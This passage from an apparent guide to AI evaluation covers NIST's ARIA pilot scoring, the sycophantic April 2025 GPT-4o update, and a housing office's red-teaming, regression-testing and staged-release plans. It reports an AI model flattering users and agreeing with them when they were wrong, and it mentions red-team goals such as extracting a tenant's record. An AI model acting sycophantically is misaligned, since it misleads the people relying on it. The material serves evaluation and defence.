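| Meal Planner | Worse service for some groups of users | 8 prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs | Get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient | Plan a meal that suits their own diet |
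| Pathfinder | False statements made with confidence | 5 prompts about a trip to Baltimore | Get an invented landmark or an impossible route | Plan a trip of their own |

In the evaluation plan, Schwartz and colleagues describe model testing as a quick confirmation that an application works, and assume that its developers have already tested it thoroughly. All sessions were to be held in English between 2 September and 30 October 2024. Each application had to start every session without memory of earlier ones, so the pilot could not examine how an application's behaviour changes as it learns about a user.

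ARIA is planned to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once it is fully running, but the pilot was much smaller. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) scores three of the pilot's applications using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. Even if all 19 field testers had tried the same application, a fault that affects one user in ten would have had a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of affecting none of them.

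A sample this small can't reveal differences between groups either. The *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had listed demographic differences in exposure to AI-generated information among the main questions for field testing. The August version omits that question but still mentions demographics among possible measures.

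### How ARIA turns answers into a risk score

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converts every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and summarises the answers to each question across sessions. For each level of testing, it then averages the question scores separately for annotators and testers, and averages those two figures to get the level's score. For field testers' answers, it uses the median instead of the mean. Model testing has no questionnaire, so its score comes from annotators alone.

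The travel planner shows the calculation. In red teaming, annotators' labels averaged 3.52 and red teamers' answers 2.24:

red teaming score = (3.52 + 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88

The last step is to take the highest of the three level scores. Greenberg and colleagues list "Maximum" as the method for this step, which matches the scores NIST (2025) published. The averages in the last row below are not part of NIST's method.

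| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST doesn't set pass marks. If a buyer set a limit of 5, the meal planner would fail on its maximum score but pass on its average, because its better results with people would offset its poor result with the script. Schwartz and colleagues warn in the design document that a single overall score can hide weaknesses behind unrelated strengths.

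Each of the three applications also got its worst (highest) score at a different level of testing, so an evaluator who had used only one method would have missed that score for two of them.

But the maximum is also flawed, because it favours measurements that happen to be too high. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 at every level and each measurement has a typical error of 1 point. The highest of three independent measurements will be about 3.85 on average, and adding a fourth would raise it to about 4.03 even though the application had not changed. Setting a separate limit for each method, as in the housing office's plan, avoids rewarding evaluators for testing less.

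Averaging at the lower levels can still hide a high score, even though the top level takes the maximum. In field testing, the travel planner scored 7.41 for superfluous content, but its overall field testing score was only 2.36. That label may not mean much, though, because all three applications scored 7.41 or 7.42 on it in field testing and 4.69 in red teaming. Such close agreement suggests that the scores reflect how annotators used the scale, or how NIST processed the labels, more than how the applications behaved.

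The choice between a median and a mean also affected the results. For the TV application, the field testers' five summary scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, with a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field testing score would fall from 4.29 to 3.46, red teaming would become the worst level, and the overall score would be 3.55.

The same five answers help explain the TV application's result. Its scores of 5.00 are in the middle of the seven-point scales for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, while its score of 0 means testers typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers. The application may have avoided spoilers by withholding too much information. Developers who saw only red teaming results might have made it even stricter.

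NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty, so a gap as small as the one between the travel planner's scores of 2.88 and 2.36 could easily be due to chance.

### Why the meal planner's results conflict

The meal planner scored 6.30 with the script but 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

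NIST's detailed scores count against the first explanation. Annotators also judged the field testing sessions, and on the five labels that both levels share, they gave the meal planner an average of 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. Field testers may still have missed some problems, but both averages come from annotators, so the testers' answers can't explain the gap.

The script is a more likely cause. Several of its eight prompts begin as if mid-conversation, with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant". If NIST sent each prompt on its own, the application would have had no earlier answer to refer to. Another prompt asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a meal would type. Chance could also explain the high scores, which Greenberg and colleagues note came from small samples.

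If NIST had used model testing as an entry check with a limit of 5, the meal planner would never have been tested with people, and it did much better with them. To guard against this, the housing office has two advisers read every benchmark question that the chatbot fails. If a question is ambiguous or unnatural, they rewrite it and run it again. They also read a sample of the questions it passed, because correcting only the failures would inflate the score.

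### How much the result depends on annotators

Seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgements about the pilot's 508 dialogues. Four of them decided whether an application had broken the rules of its scenario, and their labels changed considerably when NIST calibrated them.

| Did the application break a rule? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
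| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of an earlier answer | 223 | – |
| Share of yes among the yes and no labels | 29.4% | 18.4% |

Calibration lowered the apparent violation rate by 11 percentage points, even though the applications hadn't changed. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first contains 964 separate judgements and the second only 267. Even so, the rate before calibration could have been anywhere from 25%, if none of the "unable to determine" judgements were violations, to 40%, if all of them were.

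Schwartz and colleagues' design document calls for annotators to discuss difficult cases regularly and try to reach consensus in a formal review. If they can't, NIST keeps their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. Annotators aren't told which level a dialogue came from, though an attack is often easy to recognise.

An early mistake can also affect later labels. Under the design, annotators judge style, content and how the conversation developed only in dialogues found to break a rule. This may be why they made only 65 sets of judgements about content. If the first annotator misses a violation, nobody examines how the user reacted to it.

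The housing office's red teaming results depend more heavily on annotators than its main measure does, because the main measure uses an answer key to check whether a participant chose the right step. If a red teamer gets the chatbot to write "you probably don't need to hurry" about an eviction notice, someone has to decide whether that counts as advice to ignore the notice. Before the attacks begin, two advisers separately label the same 50 practice replies, discuss the ones they disagree about and add those examples to the instructions. If they can't settle a later case and a tenant could lose a home over it, the office counts it as a failure.

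### NIST's guidance in 2026

NIST published its report on the pilot in November 2025, more than a year after the planned end of testing. A developer who updates a chatbot every month can't wait that long for results, so organisations need to be able to run such evaluations themselves. In September 2026 NIST released the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which its publication list describes as outlining the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

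A month earlier, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for designing assessments to suit a particular organisation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation chooses "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. In the rent test, the field test would probably be an event, the questionnaire a tool, and correct action a block. The public comment period closed on 6 October.

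In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a consultant on technology risk, describes the four stages in NIST's draft. An organisation sets its goals, defines and builds the measurements, carries them out, and then questions what the results mean. Marks reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods and warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. He suggests asking what the designers of any evaluation wanted to learn, why they chose their measures, what limited the results and what they left untested.

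Marks considers the lack of a standard list of tests a strength. It makes sense to test a travel planner and a rent chatbot differently. But a supplier that designs its own assessment can make it easy to pass, and a buyer can't readily compare two suppliers that measured different things. The housing office can reduce this problem by writing its pass marks into the contract before the supplier runs any tests.

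NIST has a separate draft for the benchmark step, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers practices for testing language models and agents automatically. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could affect many people.

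OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the evidence the company had before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run without live users, generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

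ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a commentary on the episode, quotes OpenAI's account of having to decide whether to hold the update back "despite positive evaluations and A/B test results". The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI released the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers' impressions on the basis of the automated evaluations and A/B tests.

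Willison's criticism is fair, but easier to make in hindsight. Expert testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that withheld all of them would release very little. OpenAI's bigger mistake was arguably to consider only releasing or withholding the update. It could have spent a day or two measuring what made the testers uneasy, for example by giving the old and new versions 100 messages in which someone describes a bad plan and counting how often each version praised the plan.

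The A/B test is the more troubling failure for anyone who relies on staged release, because the update passed even though the test involved actual users with their own purposes. People tend to like agreement, so a test that measures whether they like a model may reward sycophancy when evaluators need to detect it. A simulated field test that relied on participants' ratings could have failed in the same way.

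The housing office can check for sycophancy by adding a false belief to some of its cases. For example, it can test the bakery worker's case both as written and with a brother who insists that tenants have a month to ask for a review. If many more people miss the 14-day limit when the brother is included, the office reads the transcripts to see whether the chatbot agreed with him or the participants ignored its correction.

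OpenAI first changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT gives the model, then restored the earlier version of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further changes to training, a wider range of evaluations, and more chances for users to test models and give feedback before release. According to the journalist Carl Franzen, OpenAI also decided that problems with a model's reliability, honesty or personality could block a release, and acknowledged that numbers alone aren't always the best guide. These changes make it easier for a tester's concern to stop an update, but someone still has to decide which concerns are serious enough to do so.

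### What to do when results conflict

The meal planner did badly on a script and better with people. The GPT-4o update did well in its measured tests and worried the people who tried it by hand. In both cases, an average of the results would have hidden the information that evaluators most needed. The housing office uses this rule instead:

A pass in one test doesn't cancel a failure in another. The failure stays open until someone has reproduced and explained it, or shown that the test was faulty. If the failure could cause serious harm, the developer delays the release until then.

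Before looking for an explanation, the office checks that both tests used the same chatbot version, instructions and rules on grants. It then scores both sets of conversations with the same labels, which NIST's data also allow for the meal planner. If the results still conflict, the pattern of disagreement usually suggests where to look for the cause.

| Conflict | Likely explanation | What the office does next |
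|---|---|---|
| Good benchmark, poor field test | People leave out facts or misread the advice | Reads failed conversations |
| Poor benchmark, good field test | The questions are unnatural, or the participants' cases are too easy | Asks people to put the failed questions in their own words |
| Good field test, serious failure in red teaming | The failure is possible but rare in ordinary use | Fixes it before release, then repeats the attack |
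| Good ratings, uneasy experts | The tests don't measure what bothers the experts | Writes a small test of that concern within a few days |
| Good field test, poor results after release | Participants or tasks differed from actual use | Compares tenants' messages with participants' messages |

The office relies on the field test to estimate how often the chatbot makes common mistakes, such as recommending a new application instead of a review. But if red teamers get the chatbot to reveal an invented tenant's record, that failure is unacceptable even if the field test had no leaks, because a single curious neighbour could get a real tenant's record the same way.

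The rule sets a time limit on minor problems so that unexplained faults don't hold up the release indefinitely. If a fault couldn't make a tenant lose money or their home, and nobody can reproduce it after a week, the office records it, releases the chatbot and monitors for it afterwards.

### Turning failures into repeatable tests

Field tests are expensive, so it makes sense to rely on them only once to find each mistake. Software developers rerun regression tests after every change to check that old faults haven't come back. The housing office can build such tests from its participants' conversations.

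Of the 1,600 participants, 796 failed to choose the right step. The office draws a random sample of 200 of their sessions, and advisers sort them by cause of failure.

| Cause of the failure | Sessions | Can an automated test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave advice without asking for a missing fact | 84 | Yes, by checking its next reply |
| The chatbot got a rule or date wrong | 36 | Yes, by comparing the reply with the current rules |
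| The advice was right, but the participant misread or ignored it | 50 | Only partly |
| The participant left early, or the cause was unclear | 30 | Rarely |

Automated tests suit the first two causes, which account for 60% of the sample. For the third, an automated test can check that the deadline appears near the start of the reply, but checking whether people now notice it requires human participants.

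Suppose a participant given the bakery worker's case typed "they turned me down what now", and the chatbot recommended applying again. The office turns this exchange into a test as follows.

First, it keeps the conversation up to the mistake and removes any personal details. It doesn't replay the rest, because the participant's next message responded to the old reply and may make no sense after a new one. A user simulator could continue the conversation, but only for groups where the office has found that the simulator behaves like people.

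Next, an adviser writes down what an acceptable reply must do. Here it must either ask what the letter says, or explain both what to do after a refusal and what to do if a document is missing. It must not recommend a new application. Requiring particular words would fail good replies that use different ones. If a language model marks the replies, an adviser checks a sample of its decisions, including some replies it passed.

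The office then writes several variations, such as a message in broken English, a longer message that leaves out the date, and one about the companion letter, which asks for a payslip. Without these, the developers might correct the model's reply to one particular message without fixing the underlying fault. The payslip version also helps detect an overcorrection, where the model tells everyone to ask for a review.

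Finally, the office runs the test on the version that failed. If that version passes every time, the test doesn't reproduce the fault. Each test needs repeated runs because a chatbot's replies vary. Ten runs would miss a mistake that occurs in 20% of replies 11% of the time, while 20 runs would miss it only about 1% of the time. Even if all 20 runs pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. For advice about evictions, the office therefore runs each test 300 times, which is affordable because no participants are involved.

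Red teamers' successful attacks go into the same collection. The developers can see two-thirds of the tests, and the office keeps the rest hidden. If a new version passes 98% of the visible tests but only 70% of the hidden ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the visible tests. The office also updates the tests when the city changes its rules, since an outdated answer key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

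The regression collection consists of past failures and leaves out problems that nobody has found yet, so its score doesn't measure the success rate for tenants. Once a revised version passes, the office therefore tries it with 100 people from each group, at a cost of £1,200. At a success rate of 80%, the overall margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the revision has made a large difference. If the result is promising, the office repeats the full field test with new cases that the developers haven't seen.

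### Releasing the chatbot in stages

Even if a later version passes the full test, the office still won't know how it will work for tenants whose money and homes are at stake. It also won't have tested the chatbot with people it didn't think to recruit, such as landlords who use it to learn how a tenant might challenge an eviction.

At first, tenants can reach the chatbot only through a link in letters that ask for a missing document. A wrong answer at this stage usually causes a delay for the tenant, and an adviser can correct the mistake. After four weeks without serious problems, the office adds the link to a randomly chosen half of its refusal letters. Anyone who mentions an eviction notice immediately gets an adviser's phone number, whatever else the chatbot tells them.

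The chatbot has no login, so the office can't match conversations to tenants' files. But it knows which tenants were randomly chosen to receive a link, so it can compare how many in each half ask for a review too late. Suppose 10% currently do. The office needs about 686 tenants in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, by the same formula it used to plan its recruitment. If it refuses 100 applications a week, reaching that number takes about 14 weeks. By then, a chatbot that caused such a rise would have led about 34 more tenants to miss the deadline.

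Those 34 tenants are the reason to run a field test first, and also a reason to act before the results are statistically clear. Advisers therefore read a random sample of 50 conversations each week. If 2% of conversations contain a particular mistake, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 64% in one week and 98% over four weeks. Before they start, tenants see a notice that staff may read their messages, and software masks names and addresses.

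Chatbot conversations don't show what tenants did afterwards, so phone advisers also ask callers whether they used the chatbot and what they understood from it. This may reveal tenants who drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reply. It misses tenants who trusted the chatbot and never called, though some of them may appear among the late requests for review.

The office decides in advance who can switch the chatbot off and for what reasons. After one confirmed case of the chatbot advising someone to ignore an eviction notice, any adviser can switch it off without waiting for a meeting. The web page and phone line stay open throughout, so tenants can still get help.

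CIRCLE's last stage, monitoring how use changes after release, has no fixed end. The supplier may replace the underlying model, the city may change its rules, and tenants may start asking about things the office never planned for. The office reruns its benchmark and regression tests after every update. It also runs them every night in case the supplier changes something without notice. The red teamers and a small group of participants also test each new model before tenants use it.
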